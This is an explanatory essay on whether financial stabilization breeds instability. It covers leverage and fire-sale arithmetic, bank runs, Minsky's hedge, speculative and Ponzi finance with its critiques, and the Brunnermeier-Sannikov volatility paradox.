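# Financial stabilization, moral hazard and the claim that stability breeds instability

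## How borrowing makes finance fragile, and how governments damp crises

Financial stabilization is any policy that reduces swings in a financial system or an economy. When markets fall or banks fail, central banks cut interest rates and lend to institutions that nobody else will fund, while governments guarantee deposits or rescue firms outright. They do this because crises also hurt people who had no part in them, such as workers whose employer loses its credit line. Economists have argued for decades over whether damping small crises makes large ones more likely. The American economist Hyman Minsky gave the best-known version of this worry in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), which people often shorten to "stability breeds instability".

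The slogan "stability breeds instability" covers several different claims. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know how borrowing turns small losses into large ones and what governments can do about it.

### Leverage and fire sales

Suppose a bank owns assets worth 100, mostly loans and securities, funded with 90 of borrowed money and 10 from its owners. The owners' share is the bank's equity, and leverage is assets divided by equity, here 100/10 = 10. The amount the bank owes is fixed, so equity absorbs the full change in the assets' value. If the assets lose 5% of their value, they are worth 95, the bank still owes 90, and equity falls to 5. The owners have lost half their money, and leverage has risen to 19 although the bank borrowed nothing new. A 10% fall would have reduced equity to zero.

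Now suppose the bank must return to leverage of 10 because its lenders, its regulator or its own risk rules require it. With equity of 5, it can hold assets of only 50. The 5% loss therefore forces it to sell 45 of assets, almost half of what it owns, and use the cash to repay debt.

| | Assets | Debt | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| After a 5% fall in prices | 95 | 90 | 5 | 19 |
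| After selling 45 of assets | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |

One bank can perhaps sell 45 without moving the market. But if many banks own similar assets, they all take the loss in the same week and all try to sell, and the investors who would normally buy are in the same trouble. If the other banks' sales push prices down a further 2% before this bank has sold anything, its assets are worth 93.1 and its equity 3.1, so its leverage is about 30. To bring leverage back to 10, it must now sell 62.1 instead of 45, and the other banks must also sell more. This is a fire sale, meaning forced selling at prices well below what a patient seller would get, in which each round of sales makes the next one larger.

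Adrian and Shin (2008), in *Liquidity and Leverage*, work through a similar balance sheet and point out that the mechanism also operates when prices rise. If prices rise by 1%, a bank with assets of 100 and a leverage target of 10 borrows another 9 to buy more assets, which can push prices up again. They then used American data from 1963 to 2006 to see who behaves this way. Households mostly did not, and their leverage fell when house prices rose. Commercial banks appeared to aim for a fixed ratio. Securities brokers and dealers, a group that included the big Wall Street investment banks, raised their leverage as their assets grew and cut it as their assets shrank. The example of a fixed target of 10 therefore understates the problem for these firms, and their leverage could also be much higher than 10. Equity at the investment bank Lehman Brothers was around 4% of assets in late 2005, which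 is leverage of about 25, so a 4% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its equity.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate this danger every year. *Banking System Vulnerability* (2025), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, assumes that all assets fall in value by the same percentage and that banks then sell assets to reduce their leverage. It measures the losses caused by those sales as a share of the banks' capital. The resulting index climbed steeply in 2022, when rising interest rates cut the value of banks' bonds, and peaked at a level last seen in 2009. By mid-2025 it had lost more than half of that increase. Borrowers other than banks can also start fire sales. The Federal Reserve's May *Financial Stability Report* (2026) put banks' capital ratios near historic highs, but also put leverage near all-time highs at hedge funds,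 which are private investment funds for large investors.

### Short-term debt and bank runs

How soon debt falls due matters as well as how much there is. Banks typically borrow short and lend long, so depositors can withdraw their money at any time, while a business may take years to repay a loan. This maturity mismatch is a large part of what banks are for, since savers want ready cash and borrowers want time to repay. It also exposes the bank to a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw because they expect others to.

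Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, illustrates this with an example based on his 1983 model with Philip Dybvig. A hundred people each deposit 1. The bank invests the 100 in projects that are worth 1 apiece if it liquidates them early and 2 apiece if it waits. It promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and 1.813 to anyone who withdraws late. Twenty-five depositors turn out to need their money early, and the bank liquidates 32 projects to pay them what it promised. The remaining 68 grow to 136, so each of the 75 patient depositors gets 136/75, or the promised 1.813.

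But a patient depositor might expect the others to withdraw early too. If more than 56 of the 100 do, those who wait will get less than the 1.28 paid for early withdrawal, so it is better to withdraw. If 79 withdraw, the bank owes them 101.12 and has only 100. The fear of a run is then enough to cause one, even though the bank's projects were good and everyone would have done better by waiting.

In the American record, runs have rarely brought down sound banks. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) argue in *Bank Failures* that most failed banks were already insolvent, meaning their assets were worth less than their debts, and that the run was usually only the trigger. Before federal deposit insurance began paying out in 1934, creditors of failed banks recovered an average of 75 cents on the dollar. Official reports on the causes of more than 2,000 failures list runs or a shortage of cash in fewer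 than 20. This evidence has limits, since winding up a bank may destroy value, which would make a sound bank look insolvent afterwards, and cash shortages seem to have played a larger part in the Great Depression than at other times. Still, the finding matters because stopping a run does not replace the money an insolvent bank has already lost.

### Four tools for damping a crisis

The broadest tool is the interest-rate cut, which helps everyone with debts or assets, whether or not they were careful. Lower rates reduce borrowers' monthly payments and raise the market price of assets that pay fixed amounts in the future. If a cut lifts the example bank's assets from 95 to 97, its equity rises from 5 to 7 and it needs to sell assets worth 27 instead of 45.

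A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to solvent institutions when nobody else will. The borrowing bank pledges assets as security, gets cash, and pays its depositors without dumping assets on the market. But the loan raises its debts along with its cash, so its equity doesn't change. Correia and colleagues report that targeted emergency lending in this century has never resolved bank distress by itself; somebody always had to restructure the banks' balance sheets as well.

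Deposit insurance can prevent runs. If the government promises that depositors will get their 1.28 or 1.813 no matter what the others do, patient depositors have no reason to withdraw early, and in Diamond's example the insurer never has to pay anyone. A government can make that promise credible because it can raise taxes. Before deposit insurance, banks facing runs often suspended withdrawals for a while, which stopped the run but also locked out people who needed their money. According to the Federal Reserve, some American funds that lend to private companies similarly capped withdrawals in 2026, when growing numbers of investors asked for their money back. Federal deposit insurance, which the United States created in 1933, sharply reduced the number of bank failures that involved runs, but it did not end waves of failures, for the reason already given.

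The remaining tool is the bailout, which is public support that spares a failing firm or its creditors losses they would otherwise have borne. If the government gives the example bank 5 in return for new shares, the bank's equity is 10 again, its assets are 100, and it doesn't have to sell anything. Governments can also pay off a firm's creditors while letting its owners lose everything. In practice, bailouts and last-resort loans are hard to tell apart, because during a panic nobody knows for certain which banks are solvent, and a loan the bank never repays amounts to a bailout.

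All four tools limit somebody's losses, which may create moral hazard. This means taking more risk, or watching risk less, because someone else will bear part of the loss. An insured depositor, for example, has little reason to ask what the bank does with the money. Diamond notes that insurance can create bad incentives where regulation is poorly designed. Correia and colleagues describe how supervisors in the United States now close failing banks more often than panicking depositors do, so supervisors bear more of the responsibility for spotting insolvent banks.

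### Why a calm record can hide a large loss

Volatility is the size of ordinary ups and downs, usually measured as a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a result from the average. Tail risk is the chance of rare, very large losses. Stabilization policy can easily lower volatility while tail risk stays the same or rises, though people tend to treat the two as one thing. Here are ten years of results, in per cent, for two made-up portfolios.

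| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumpy | +14 | −8 | +12 | −9 | +15 | −7 | +13 | −8 | +14 | +4 |
| Smooth | +5 | +7 | +6 | +6 | +7 | +5 | +6 | +7 | +5 | −14 |

Bumpy and Smooth both average 4% a year. Smooth is much safer by the usual measure, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points against Bumpy's 10 or so, but its worst year is −14% and Bumpy's is −9%. Leaving interest aside, an owner who starts each year with leverage of 10 would lose nine-tenths of the equity in Bumpy's worst year. Smooth's worst year would take all of it and some of the lenders' money too. Smooth's returns have negative skewness, which means that large falls are bigger or more common than large rises. At the end of year nine, before the 14% loss, Smooth's measured volatility would have been below 1 percentage point.

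Whole economies can show a similar pattern. *Macrofinancial History and the New Business Cycle Facts* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2016) found that advanced economies with more credit had somewhat smaller swings in output but more tail risk. This correlation does not establish whether the calm contributed to the crashes.

### Three claims behind one slogan

People who say that stability breeds instability may mean that calm changes how people borrow. After ten years of small losses, a lender who used to ask for a 20% down payment accepts 5%, and a company that kept spare cash stops doing so. Neither has to be foolish or expect a rescue, since the recent record does look safe, as Smooth's did in year nine. To support this claim, a researcher has to show that leverage rises when measured risk falls. The researcher must also show, which is harder, that the extra leverage makes the next crash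 worse than it would otherwise have been. Adrian and Shin (2013), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, provide part of the evidence for the first step. They find that banks carry more leverage when their value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss they should exceed only rarely, is low.

Others who say that stability breeds instability mean that expecting a rescue changes incentives, which is moral hazard on the scale of a whole financial system. This can happen without a calm period, because an investor who is sure of a bailout has reason to gamble in a turbulent year too. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of the guarantee from the general mood, for instance by comparing similar firms with and without protection, or the same firms before and after a guarantee changes. They also have to look at what protected firms do with the money they borrow. Cheap borrowing alone doesn't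 show that a firm has changed its behavior, because a lender who expects the government to pay will charge less even if the firm runs itself exactly as before.

Another claim is that hidden losses remove information. A small loss can reveal a weakness that could later cause a much larger one, and if a central bank steps in before the loss occurs, perhaps nobody finds the weakness. To support this claim, the evidence must show that small losses exposed the weakness that mattered, that people who saw them changed their behaviour, and that they could not have learned the same thing with less harm. The last condition is hard to meet. Correia, Luck and Verner, in *Failing Banks* (2026), found that simple ratios from published accounts go a long way towards predicting which American banks failed between 1863 and 2024, so much of the warning was in the accounts before any crisis. But somebody has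 to make a weak bank write its losses down. In Liberty Street Economics' *How Do Banking Supervisors Deal with Failing Banks?* (2026), New York Fed researchers present evidence that supervisors require troubled banks to recognize potential losses, and that the figures in the accounts partly result from that pressure.

The source of the calm also matters. An economy may have a quiet decade because no large shock hit it or because a central bank offset the shocks that did. The claim about borrowing applies in both cases, since a lender looking back on ten good years has little way of telling luck from policy. Moral hazard needs a rescuer, so natural calm alone cannot produce it. Natural calm also hides no warning about weak firms, because nothing has tested them, whereas policy may hide one by making someone else cover the losses when a test comes. *Minsky Crisis* (2011), a working paper from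 the Levy Economics Institute, describes policy-made calm as a loop in which institutions limit booms and slumps, the resulting stability changes behaviour until a boom breaks out anyway, and a cushioned crash rewards the people whose risk-taking caused it. This account combines the claims about borrowing and rescue, but evidence for one does not prove the other.

A list of crises that followed quiet years cannot show whether stabilization does more harm than good, because every crisis follows a period without one. Such a list is no argument against stabilization if the calm was natural. Even if policy produced the calm, the critic has to estimate what would have happened without the policy, including any small crises. Suppose that a policy prevents nine losses of 5 but enlarges a tenth from 20 to 30. The large crisis is worse, but the total loss falls from 65 to 30. The policy would do net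 harm only if a loss of 30 did damage far out of proportion to its size, as it might if it brought down the banking system.

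## Minsky's argument that calm periods weaken finance

Hyman Minsky (1919–1996) had just entered his teens when the American banking system collapsed in the winter of 1932–33. He called that collapse "It" and spent much of his career asking whether It could happen again. His answer became the financial instability hypothesis, which holds that a capitalist economy produces its own financial crises, even without a war or a central bank's mistake. In his view, these crises originate in the good times before them, which change how people borrow and lend.

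Minsky wrote several versions of the argument. The shortest is the 1992 working paper. A 1977 article explains the steps in more detail, and Minsky (1982) reprinted it with a new introduction about policy in *Can “It” Happen Again?*

### From promises of cash to thinner margins

Minsky's 1992 paper begins with how debt works. A company that borrows to build a factory gets money now and commits to fixed payments on set dates, but it can only estimate the profits that are supposed to cover them. When the two sides negotiate, the businessman is enthusiastic about the profit forecast and the banker is skeptical. They settle on a loan with some margin of safety, which is the gap between what the borrower expects to earn and what it has promised to pay.

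The size of that margin depends on what people remember. The 1977 article begins with an economy that had trouble fairly recently and is now doing well. Lenders remember the trouble, so they want a margin wide enough to cover the payments even in a bad year. Over several good years, borrowers pay on time and the ones who borrowed most do best. In Minsky's words, "it paid to lever". In hindsight, the old margins were clearly wider than necessary, so bankers and their clients agree on thinner ones. The extra borrowing pushes up the price of existing buildings and machines, which makes it worthwhile to produce new ones. Spending on the new ones adds to profits, which makes the thinner margins look justified too. Minsky concluded that the basic instability of a capitalist economy is upward, from doing well to a speculative boom.

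Bankers, whom Minsky called "merchants of debt", speed this up because they earn money by finding new ways to lend. His examples from the 1960s and 1970s include negotiable certificates of deposit, which are large bank deposits that the owner can sell, and real estate investment trusts, which raised money from investors to put into property.

Minsky thought the United States after the Second World War fitted the pattern. Households and companies came out of the war with plenty of cash and government bonds, and they held on to both because they remembered the Depression. Over the next two decades they slowly let their debts grow relative to their incomes. In a 1963 essay, Minsky tried to measure how far this had gone. He divided national output by the stock of assets whose value doesn't depend on how the economy is doing, mainly government debt and currency. The ratio was 5.0 in 1929, 0.8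 in 1945 and 2.1 in 1962. By this measure, the economy had lost some of its protection since 1945 but was still much better protected than in 1929. The first serious credit crunch since the war came in 1966.

### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky sorted borrowers by comparing their cash income with the payments due on their debts. Suppose a firm has 100 a year left after paying wages, suppliers and taxes. It owes 800 at 5% interest, so it pays 40 in interest this year. It must also repay 50 of the principal, which leaves it with 10. This is hedge finance, in which income covers both interest and principal.

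After some good years, the firm and its bank decide it can carry more debt. It now owes 1,200 at 5%, with 100 of principal due each year. It can pay the interest of 60, but the 40 left over doesn't cover the principal, so it has to borrow 60 from one lender to finish repaying another. Minsky called this speculative finance. A firm can go on like this for decades, as long as lenders keep renewing its loans.

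If interest rates rise to 10% and the firm pays the new rate on all its debt, it owes 120 in interest, which is more than it earns. It must borrow 20 to cover the interest and another 100 to repay principal. This is Ponzi finance, named after Charles Ponzi, who paid earlier depositors in Boston with money from newer ones. If nothing changes, the firm will owe 1,322 after five years.

| | Income | Interest | Principal due | Total due | Type of finance |
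|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 800 at 5% | 100 | 40 | 50 | 90 | Hedge |
| Debt of 1,200 at 5% | 100 | 60 | 100 | 160 | Speculative |
| Debt of 1,200 at 10% | 100 | 120 | 100 | 220 | Ponzi |

The name Ponzi doesn't imply fraud here. A company that builds a factory with short-term loans may well borrow to pay the interest until the factory opens, and Minsky thought that much ordinary investment worked this way. A firm can also become a Ponzi borrower without a rise in interest rates if its income falls. At 5%, this happens to the firm with debt of 1,200 if its income falls below 60, and to the firm with debt of 800 only if its income falls below 40.

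One sentence in the 1992 paper is misleading. After explaining that speculative borrowers must replace old debt with new debt, Minsky writes that banks, and governments and companies with short-term debt, are "typically hedge units". He must have meant speculative units. In the 1977 article he says that a bank with short-term deposits normally engages in speculative finance, and a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money at any time could hardly do anything else.

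Minsky sums up the argument in what he calls two theorems. The first is that an economy has some "financing regimes under which it is stable" and others under which it is unstable. It tends to be stable while hedge finance dominates and unstable when speculative and Ponzi finance make up a large share of financing. The second is that "over periods of prolonged prosperity" the economy moves from stable to unstable finance. The paper contains no proof of either theorem. Economists have since built formal versions, including the model behind SUERF's *Evaluating the Financial Instability Hypothesis* (2025), in which even regulators can share the market's optimism.

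### How the boom ends

A hedge borrower needs customers, but a speculative borrower also needs financial markets to work every time it renews a loan, so a rise in interest rates hurts the speculative borrower more. In the 1992 paper, rates rise because a central bank is trying to bring down inflation. In the 1982 introduction, borrowers also contribute to the rise. If many of them are borrowing to pay interest, a higher rate makes them borrow more, and their extra demand for loans can push the rate up again.

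Higher rates also reduce the value of what the borrower owns. An income of 100 a year forever is worth 2,000 when interest rates are 5%, because 2,000 in the bank would earn the same amount. At 10% it is worth 1,000. The firm that owes 1,200 had equity of 800 before the rise, and afterwards its debts exceed its assets by 200. The equity of the firm that owes 800 falls from 1,200 to 200, but it remains solvent.

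Selling assets may not help. Suppose the firm with debt of 1,200 sells a fifth of its business at the new, lower value. It gets 200, which cuts its debt to 1,000 and its interest to 100. But its income falls to 80, so it is still 20 short. In a fire sale it would get less than 200 for the same assets, and its shortfall would grow. Minsky expected this forced selling to lead to a collapse in asset values.

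Lenders also lower their estimates of how much debt is safe much faster than they raise them. They may spend years testing how thin a margin they can accept, but one firm's default, anywhere in the economy, can make them all reconsider within weeks. They then lend less, companies invest less, and profits fall even at firms that borrowed carefully.

### How deficits and central-bank lending put a floor under the crash

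Minsky borrowed an argument from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki to explain why less investment means lower profits. Suppose that workers spend all their wages and owners spend none of their profits. Firms that make consumer goods pay 700 in wages. Firms that make machines pay 100 in wages and sell the machines to other companies for 150. The workers spend their 800 on consumer goods, so the consumer-goods firms make a profit of 100 and the machine makers a profit of 50. Total profits are 150, the same amount that companies spent on machines.

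In a panic, companies might spend only 90 on machines, and the machine makers might pay only 60 in wages. Workers then spend 760, the consumer-goods firms earn profits of 60, the machine makers earn 30, and total profits fall to 90. But if the government borrows 60 and pays it out as unemployment benefit, and people spend it, the consumer-goods firms' profits rise to 120 and total profits are 150 again. In this simple model, profits equal investment plus the government deficit.

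The American government of the 1920s was too small for its deficits to matter much. By the 1970s it was large enough that a recession caused a big deficit almost automatically, as tax receipts fell and benefit payments rose. In *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy*, Minsky (1986) credited these deficits and last-resort lending by the Federal Reserve with preventing a depression in 1975 and 1982, when banks, companies and cities were admitting to financial trouble almost daily. Because of the lending, holders of shaky assets didn't have to dump them, and the deficits kept up the profits companies used to pay their debts.

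These two supports limit how far a crash can go, and Minsky thought that they also change what people learn from the crisis. If the Federal Reserve steps in when a new kind of short-term debt is about to fail, the debt gets paid, and a practice that nearly caused a disaster is seen as a success and can spread. This argument differs from moral hazard in that lenders don't need to have expected a rescue, only to have been repaid.

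Minsky saw the same sequence after 1966, when the Federal Reserve helped banks through the credit crunch. It intervened again after the collapse of the railroad company Penn Central in 1969–70 and the failure of Franklin National, a bank with assets of $5 billion, in 1974. It also stepped in when the Hunt family's silver speculation went wrong in 1980. Each time, a recession followed, the government's deficit grew, and the economy recovered with higher inflation than before.

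Minsky expected inflation to be the main harm from the floor, but later evidence did not support this well. In his 1986 book he described last-resort lending as an almost everyday event, yet inflation was unusually steady from the mid-1980s until 2007, the period economists call the Great Moderation. The argument survives only if the harm appeared elsewhere, for instance in house and share prices. That may be right, but Minsky's texts of 1977 and 1982 emphasize consumer prices.

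### Why he still wanted the floor

Minsky's argument could be taken as a reason for governments to let crises run, so that lenders learn to be careful. He considered something close to this in 1982, when he set out the choices in a table according to whether the central bank lends freely in a crisis and whether the government runs a deficit.

| | Government runs a deficit | Government tries to balance its budget |
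|---|---|---|
| **Central bank lends early** | 1974–75: quick recovery, then higher inflation | Possible in 1930–31: a worse recession, but no Great Depression if the loans came in time |
| **Central bank holds back** | An option in the 1980s: bankruptcies, a long recession, then cautious finance | 1929–32: the Great Depression |

In the bottom-left case, the central bank lets firms fail while deficits keep the economy from collapsing altogether. Minsky agreed that the bankruptcies would teach caution and that a period of calm growth should eventually follow. But the country would go through a long, deep recession for caution that would not last, because people would experiment with debt again once growth was calm. He hoped the Federal Reserve would never again stand aside while the solvency of financial institutions declined.

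Minsky preferred to keep the government's floor under the economy and restrain the borrowing it encourages. In the 1977 article he called for a "good financial society" that limits speculative finance by banks and businesses. In the 1986 book he wanted reform on the scale of Franklin Roosevelt's first six years as president, with controls on how banks and capital-heavy companies fund themselves. He also wanted the very largest companies reduced to a more manageable size where their difficulties threaten the whole economy. He wanted government to spend more on research and infrastructure and less on supporting consumption, because he thought such investment would make steady growth easier.

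Minsky's argument did not call for a smaller safety net. Slides from the Levy Economics Institute, where he worked in his last years, quote his 1960 proposal to let approved bond dealers and finance houses borrow from the Federal Reserve "now, when no crisis threatens". In 1982 he wrote that he was more confident diagnosing problems than prescribing remedies. He also didn't think any set of rules would work forever. According to *Minsky Crisis*, the controls of the early postwar years no longer served the economy well by the 1980s, partly because finance had changed and partly because governments had deliberately dismantled some of them.

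### Does company debt have to rise in a boom?

The best-known theoretical objection uses Kalecki's argument about profits against Minsky. Lavoie and Seccareccia (2001), in *Minsky's financial fragility hypothesis*, accused him of a fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of one firm is true of all firms together. Suppose a firm borrows 100 and buys a machine. Under the simple assumptions above, the 100 ends up as profit at other firms, which deposit it in the bank. Companies as a group have then added 200 in assets (the machine and the deposits), 100 in debt and 100 in equity. Leverage on this new business is therefore 2, however many times they repeat it. If they started with leverage above 2, the boom would lower it. Each firm may try to raise its own leverage, but its spending adds to the other firms' equity. Economists call this the paradox of debt.

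Caverzasi (2013), in *The Missing Macro Link*, replied that the result depends on companies keeping all their profits. In practice they pay dividends, and shareholders save part of them. If companies pay out half their profits and shareholders save a fifth of what they receive, Caverzasi's formula implies that companies retain only about 83 for every 100 they invest. Their debt rises by 100 and their assets by 183, which gives leverage of 2.2 on the new business.

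Interest also reduces the profits that companies retain. In Caverzasi's example, companies borrow 100 a year for investment, pay 4% on their loans and earn 2% on their deposits, while banks keep the difference. Retained profits are 100 in the first year and 98 in the second, and by the 37th year the companies are making a loss.

This reply shows that the hypothesis is logically sound, but not that it holds generally. If dividends and saving stay at the same rates, and interest is too small to matter, leverage moves toward 2.2 and then stops. It keeps climbing only if something else changes or if interest is large. Caverzasi himself grants that Minsky lacked rigor in extending his argument from one firm to the whole economy.

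The paradox of debt concerns only leverage, but finance can also become more fragile without any rise in leverage. If the hedge borrower with debt of 800 at 5% switches to shorter loans, so that 100 of principal falls due each year instead of 50, it owes 140 this year and earns 100. It is now a speculative borrower, although its debt hasn't grown. *The problem of increasing fragility in the “financial instability hypothesis”* distinguishes high leverage, which exposes a company to a fall in profits, from short-term debt, which exposes it to a rise in interest rates.

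Household debt matters as well as corporate debt. In his 1963 essay, Minsky reported that the ratio of debt to income had risen for both households and companies in the expansions of the 1920s and the postwar years. By 1962 the household ratio was above its 1929 level, while the corporate ratio was still well below its own, so a theory covering only companies would have missed much of the new debt.

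Bellofiore (2026), in *Finance, Capitalist Evolution, and Structural Reform*, accepts the objection. He drops the claim that company leverage must rise steadily in every expansion and reads the hypothesis as a tendency that depends on institutions. Whether a particular boom makes finance fragile then depends on how profits arise, how far margins of safety have shrunk, how easily borrowers can refinance and what policymakers do. In a shorter essay for Jacobin, *Hyman Minsky Was a Powerful Critic of Capitalism* (2026), he explains that the weak point moves because lenders compete by inventing ways around existing constraints. This is probably the most defensible version of the theory, but it loses some of the slogan's appeal because it no longer implies that the next calm period must end badly.

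### Can the hypothesis fail a test?

Minsky's hypothesis is hard to refute because it describes a tendency that institutions can offset. If a boom ends in a crash, the hypothesis seems right, but if it doesn't, a defender can say that policy contained the crash or that margins hadn't yet become thin enough. Minsky also never said how many good years make a "prolonged" prosperity. According to Vercelli (2009), in *Minsky Moments, Russell Chickens, and Gray Swans*, critics such as the economist James Tobin accused him of "implicit theorizing", meaning that he didn't spell out his assumptions or their implications, and most academic economists dismissed the hypothesis for that reason.

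Vercelli accepts much of the criticism but thinks the dismissal was a mistake. He argues that new theories often start out vague, and that economists needed almost two centuries to turn Adam Smith's invisible hand into a rigorous model. The comparison is a fair reason to keep working on the idea, but not to believe it in the meantime.

In the 1963 essay, Minsky came closer to a testable claim. He supposed that, for a fall in income of a given size, a spiral of defaults and falling prices cannot start if debt is below a certain level relative to income, and must start if debt is above a second, higher level. Between the two levels, the chance of a spiral rises with debt. A researcher could therefore specify the dangerous range before a crisis and compare the prediction with what happened. But Minsky gave no figures for the two levels, and others did the statistical work much later.

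Vercelli also points out that none of the three types of borrower covers a firm that is already insolvent. Under Minsky's cash-flow test, the firm in the example with debt of 1,200 at 10% is a Ponzi borrower. But its assets are worth only 1,000, and it will never repay its debt unless its income rises. A Ponzi borrower whose factory opens next year is in a much better position. Vercelli therefore uses two continuous measures, one for whether a firm can pay its bills now and one for whether it can expect to pay them in the long run. He adds a separate group for distressed firms, because the course of a crisis depends heavily on whether somebody rescues or restructures them.

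### Why would lenders forget?

The argument depends on caution fading. Minsky says in a note to the 1977 article that he needs to assume only that the memory of past trouble "lingers", but he doesn't say for how long. A critic can fairly ask why professional lenders, who have read about earlier crashes, would treat ten good years as proof of safety.

One explanation for why calm periods weaken finance is psychological. In *Hyman Minsky and behavioral finance*, Pressman (2018) interprets Minsky as arguing that repaid loans make lenders optimistic, that optimism leads to riskier loans, and that people copy one another. In good times banks also press for looser regulation. Minsky wrote that success makes people disregard the possibility of failure (quoted in *Why Capitalism Fails*, Common Dreams, 2009).

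Vercelli offers an explanation that does not depend on forgetfulness, using a parable adapted from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A flock of chickens runs to the farmer every morning and gets fed. One of them notices that older chickens have disappeared from time to time and begins to worry, but the others blame a fox and point out that the farmer has promised a stronger fence. Almost all their evidence comes from good mornings, and they have an explanation for the exceptions. Lenders in a long boom have the same kind of evidence, as did the owner of the Smooth portfolio in year nine.

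Competition may also partly explain why margins of safety shrink. A banker who insists on wide margins in a boom loses clients to banks that don't, and may lose them for years before the caution proves justified. Margins would then shrink even if every banker remembered the last crash. Comparing bankers who lived through a crash with younger colleagues facing the same competitors could, in principle, distinguish the explanations. The experienced bankers should lend more cautiously if fading memory is the cause, but their experience should make little difference if competition is.

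## Models in which lower measured risk leads to larger crashes

Minsky's argument depends on lenders becoming less careful as good years pass. But a bank can also become more fragile while applying the same rule as strictly as before. Economists have built several models in which calm periods cause damage even though everyone behaves sensibly. Some of these models support a weaker claim than "stability breeds instability".

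### The same risk limit in a quieter market

Suppose a bank follows a simple value-at-risk limit that requires equity of at least three standard deviations of the yearly return on its assets. With volatility at 4%, a bank with assets of 100 holds equity of 12, so its leverage is 8.3. If volatility falls to 2%, the limit requires equity of only 6, so the bank borrows 6 and pays it out to its owners, raising its leverage to 16.7.

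If the assets then lose 10% of their value, the bank is bankrupt and its lenders lose 4. With its old equity of 12, the bank would have lost 83% of that and survived.

Nobody relaxed the rule, and the bank had some reason to feel safe. A 10% loss is 2.5 standard deviations when volatility is 4%, and 5 when it is 2%. If returns followed a bell curve, a loss at least that large would happen about once in 160 years at 4% volatility and once in 3.5 million years at 2%.

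The result therefore depends on the rare loss not shrinking as much as everyday volatility. If the worst loss had also halved, to 5%, the bank would have lost 5 of its 6, which is again 83%, so it would have been no worse off than before. A worst loss between 5% and 10% would still have left it worse off. House prices might fit this pattern, since a quiet economy can smooth their monthly changes without limiting how far they could eventually fall.

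The rule also forces the bank to sell assets when volatility rises. If volatility returns to 4% before the bank has lost anything, its equity of 6 supports assets of only 50, so it has to sell half of what it owns. If many banks follow the same rule, this can start a fire sale.

Banks may also borrow more as asset prices rise because they can issue short-term debt that people treat like cash, as in the model in *Inside Money, Procyclical Leverage, and Banking Catastrophes* (2014).

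### Why fire sales survive when outside risk is low

In the risk-limit example, the 10% loss comes from outside the financial system. Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014) explain in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* how the system can produce such a loss itself, even when very little goes wrong outside it.

Two groups in the model can own the economy's machines. "Experts", who stand for banks and the businesses they fund, get 11 units of output a year from 100 machines, while households get only 7. Experts would own all the machines if they could sell shares to households. The model rules this out, on the grounds that people who run a business need a stake in it. Experts can therefore raise money only by borrowing, and their own equity takes every loss.

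News about how productive the machines are changes their value with volatility σ, which is the outside risk. The price of a machine, *q*, also moves because experts and households trade, and its volatility *s* is the inside risk. Whoever owns a machine bears both, σ + *s*. One number describes the state of the economy, the experts' share of total wealth:

η = experts' equity / (price of a machine × number of machines)

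When η is high, experts own all the machines. After enough losses, the experts sell some to households, who pay less because they run the machines less well. In the paper's main example, a machine would be worth 1.2 if experts could always own it, and 0.8 if households had to keep it forever.

These sales start a fire-sale spiral, and the model gives its size. Let *L* be the experts' leverage and *e* the percentage by which the price falls when η falls by 1%. Bad news that destroys 1% of the machines' value reduces η by (*L* − 1)%, which lowers the price by φ = (*L* − 1) × *e* per cent. That fall hits the experts' equity again, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives

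σ + *s* = σ / (1 − φ)

Suppose *e* is 0.1. At leverage of 5, φ is 0.4 and a 1% loss grows to 1.7%. At leverage of 9, φ is 0.8 and the same loss grows to 5%.

Experts in the model know all this and choose their leverage accordingly. They don't dislike risk as such, but they want to have money in a crisis, when machines are cheap. Let θ be the value to an expert of one more dollar of equity, *v* the volatility of θ, and *r* the interest rate. Then, whenever experts own machines,

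expected return on machines − *r* = *v* × (σ + *s*)

The left side is the gain from borrowing to buy machines, and the right side is the compensation experts need for losing money just when money is most useful. Experts are also impatient. Once they have enough equity that θ falls to 1, another dollar in the business is worth no more to them than a dollar spent, so they pay out any further profit. This determines how much equity they hold in normal times, which is less when outside risk is low.

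Brunnermeier and Sannikov solved the model for several levels of outside risk. The leverage figures below are one divided by their values of η in normal times.

| Outside risk (σ) | Normal leverage | Highest inside risk (*s*) | Time when households own some machines | Time when they own over half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 6.6% | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.0 | 6.7% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 6.4 | 6.5% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
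| 0.1% | 10.1 | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

Outside risk falls by 99% from the top row to the bottom, yet the highest inside risk hardly changes. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this the volatility paradox. It happens partly because leverage rises, and partly because the price can still fall towards 0.8, which depends on how badly households run the machines and not on σ. In earlier models the economy was certain to recover after a shock, so a small drop in price was enough to attract buyers. Here a buyer has to worry that the price will keep falling. Like the 10% loss in the risk-limit example, the gap between 1.2 and 0.8 doesn't shrink when everyday volatility does.

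Leverage rises only about fivefold, whereas a three-standard-deviation rule would have let it rise a hundredfold. The experts keep some equity because they expect fire sales.

### What the volatility paradox does not prove

The table only partly supports the idea that calm makes crises worse. When outside risk falls from 10% to 0.1%, the share of time that households own some of the machines falls from 14% to 3%, and total volatility at its worst, σ + *s*, falls from 16.6% to 6.4%. But crises in the model don't disappear as outside risk approaches zero.

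Crises can, however, start sooner when outside risk is very low. Starting from normal conditions, experts begin selling to households after 24 years on average when outside risk is 10%, 26 years when it is 1%, and only 3 years when it is 0.1%. The share of time in crisis is about the same at 1% and 0.1%, so crises are probably more frequent but shorter at 0.1%. Brunnermeier and Sannikov also prove that, in the deepest crises, the experts' share of wealth is more volatile when outside risk is lower. They chose the model's numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so these figures are not forecasts for any real economy.

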